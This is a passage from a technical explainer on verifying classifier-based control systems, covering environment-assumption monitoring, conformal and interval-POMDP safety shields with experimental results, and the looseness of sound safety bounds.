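
The second experiment adds image noise to the Mountain Car problem from earlier. The reported satisfaction level is 0.9991, but for a car that starts well up the slope, at or near its top speed, so it doesn't have to build up momentum, which is the hard part of the task. The researchers name the size of the models as the main limitation of their method.

In both experiments, a stricter soundness level made the ranges wider. This lowered the satisfaction level but raised the conformance confidence, since wider ranges are more likely to fit a new environment. A developer who wants a claim that is more likely to hold in a new environment therefore has to accept a weaker one.

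A developer with plenty of data from the new street could also compute new ranges and run the model checker again. Checking the old ranges is quicker, and useful if other approvals already depend on the old model. Either way, the new data have to represent future use, and data collected in June may not fit the same street in December.

### Assumptions that the system can monitor

Some changes happen only after deployment, so the system has to detect them itself. Seshia and colleagues propose introspective environment modelling, in which the designer looks for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee the requirement and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. If people share control of the system, they should also be able to understand the assumptions, so that the system can explain why it may be unable to meet its requirement.

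Ideally, the assumptions would be the weakest ones sufficient for the guarantee, because it would then apply as often as possible. Seshia and colleagues accept that a stronger assumption may be necessary if the weakest one is too hard to monitor. For the car, a weak assumption would be that the classifier's current error rates are within the ranges used in the analysis. The car can't check this from a single image, because it would need to know the correct label. A stronger assumption is that the light is above a certain level, the camera lens is clean and the car is on a street that the developer has tested. The car can monitor these conditions with a light meter, a lens check and a map. However, it will sometimes slow down or hand over control unnecessarily, for example on a dark street where the classifier works well.

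Monitoring the stronger assumption helps only if it implies the weaker one. For example, a light meter detects darkness but not an unusual costume. According to Seshia and colleagues, extracting assumptions that a system can monitor had been feasible in simple cases but needed more research to become practical.

A check in deployment may also detect a change only after the classifier has made several errors. Suppose the car later detects every pedestrian it passes with a short-range sensor, so it can count the classifier's misses, and it raises an alarm after five misses in a row. If misses are independent and occur at the expected rate of 0.2, there is a false alarm about once in every 3,900 pedestrians. If the miss rate jumps to 0.6, the alarm comes after about 30 pedestrians on average, of whom the classifier has missed about 18. An alarm after three misses in a row would come sooner,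 after about 9 pedestrians, but false alarms would occur about once in every 155. The light meter can react before the first miss, but only to a change that somebody anticipated.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is a component that checks each action the controller proposes and blocks it if it is too dangerous. Designing one is fairly simple if the agent always knows the true state, since the designer can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. With imperfect perception, the shield has to consider every state the agent could plausibly be in.

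*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, the method that produced the error bounds for different regions in an earlier section. It turns the classifier's single answer into a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If an aircraft could be either on the centre line or slightly left of it, steering right may be safe in both cases. If it could be near either edge of the taxiway, there may be no action that is safe in both cases, and the shield would then block every action. This is acceptable for a system that can stop and call a human operator, but not for one that has to keep moving.

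The researchers tested the shield on a simulated robot following the centre line of a taxiway, with 15 possible states and runs of up to 30 steps. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but the sets of possible states grew and the robot got stuck more often. At 95% it seldom got stuck and completed more runs than a robot whose shield relied on the classifier's single answer, but at the higher levels it completed fewer.

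The 95% holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the shield breaks this condition. By blocking some actions, it changes which positions the robot visits and therefore which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues explain that this prevents them from proving even that a single permitted action is safe with the intended probability. They suggest alternating between collecting data with the shield in place and recalibrating, but leave this for future work. Their theorem about whole runs applies only when perception is perfect.

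#### Keeping a set of beliefs

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by working with the classifier's error rates for each true state. A controller that visits the left edge more often will see more images from there, but this doesn't change how often the classifier mistakes the left edge for the centre. Their method estimates a range for each of these rates with a Clopper–Pearson interval.

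The shield keeps track of the agent's belief. As the error rates are only known to lie within ranges, there is a whole set of possible beliefs. In a small example from the paper, the system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier then gives a label that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

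(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.538

and at most 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires a probability of 0.5 allows it, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the middle of every range would put the probability at about 0.73 and allow the action in both cases.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield uses a simpler set that contains it. The shield also lets the error rates vary separately at every step. Scarbro and Mangal chose this because the guarantee then holds even if the rates change, and because the shield doesn't have to reconsider the whole history after each observation.

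Each shield ran 200 times per setting. For each shield, the table shows the threshold with the fewest failures in tests with error rates drawn at random from their ranges. The single-belief shield treats the estimated rates as exact. TaxiNet has 16 states here, and Obstacle is a grid in which the agent must avoid certain cells but can receive only three different observations.

| Test and shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
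|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| TaxiNet, set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |
| Obstacle, single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle, set of beliefs | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The set of beliefs reduced failures in both tests, but on Obstacle it also led the shield to block every action at some point in four out of five runs. When the researchers instead searched the ranges for the error rates that would cause the most failures, the set of beliefs again led to fewer failures on TaxiNet (27% against 37.5%), but also to fewer safe completions (38.5% against 48.5%).

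They also compared the set-of-beliefs shield with the conformal shield, using data from the 2025 study. At its lowest failure rate, 12.5%, the conformal shield got stuck in 85.5% of runs and finished safely in 2%. The set-of-beliefs shield failed in 32% and finished safely in 22%. In a test with more informative observations, the choice of shield made almost no difference. For the two largest models, the set of beliefs took too long to compute.

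In all these tests, the classifier's true error rates were inside the ranges. The guarantee also assumes this, so neither the theorem nor the experiments cover an aircraft whose camera has become dirtier than any in the data.

### When a sound bound is too weak to use

A lower bound can be correct and still say very little. Scarbro and Mangal prove that if each permitted action is safe with probability at least b, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least b^H. (This is the formula for their four test systems, where a safe action never leads out of the safe states.) They compare this bound with the share of runs that had no failure, counting stuck runs as safe:

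| Test | Threshold b | Steps | Guaranteed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.90 | 20 | 0.122 | 0.745 |
| TaxiNet | 0.95 | 20 | 0.358 | 0.660 |
| Obstacle | 0.85 | 25 | 0.017 | 0.88 |
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 25 | 0.277 | 0.94 |

A guarantee of 0.017 is too low to be of use in deciding whether to deploy the system. It is this low because the proof assumes the worst at every step and multiplies the results. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 on TaxiNet almost tripled the guarantee, but the observed safety fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. A higher guarantee therefore doesn't always mean a safer system.

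Guaranteeing 90% safety over 20 steps would take a threshold of about 0.995. On Obstacle, a threshold of 0.95 already left the agent stuck in about 80% of runs, so a stricter one would probably stop it from doing anything. The guarantee from Scarbro and colleagues' theorem for perfect perception also weakens over many steps. If each permitted action carries a risk of up to 10%, the bound on the probability of failure reaches 96% after 30 steps.

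Coarse models are another cause. In a separate comparison using the waypoint agent, Peper and colleagues varied the tile size. The satisfaction level was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.067 with 0.8 units, 0.695 with 0.75 units and 0.9998 with 0.5 units. A developer who stopped at the first result might have rejected a good agent because the tiles were too wide. The bounds of Cleaveland and colleagues also became very loose with wide bins.

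When the lower end of the range is too low, the upper end helps show whether the system is unsafe or the analysis is inconclusive. Suppose a car has to stop on at least 99% of its approaches. If the model gives a range of 0.30 to 0.60, the developer can reject the car, provided the ranges for the error rates are right. If the range is 0.30 to 0.995, the analysis is inconclusive, and the developer can try smaller bins, collect more images or count failures in complete runs. The 200 runs on TaxiNet, for example, put its safety at a threshold of 0.90 between about 0.68 and 0.80. This is much more informative than "at least 0.122", but it applies only to the error rates used in those runs.
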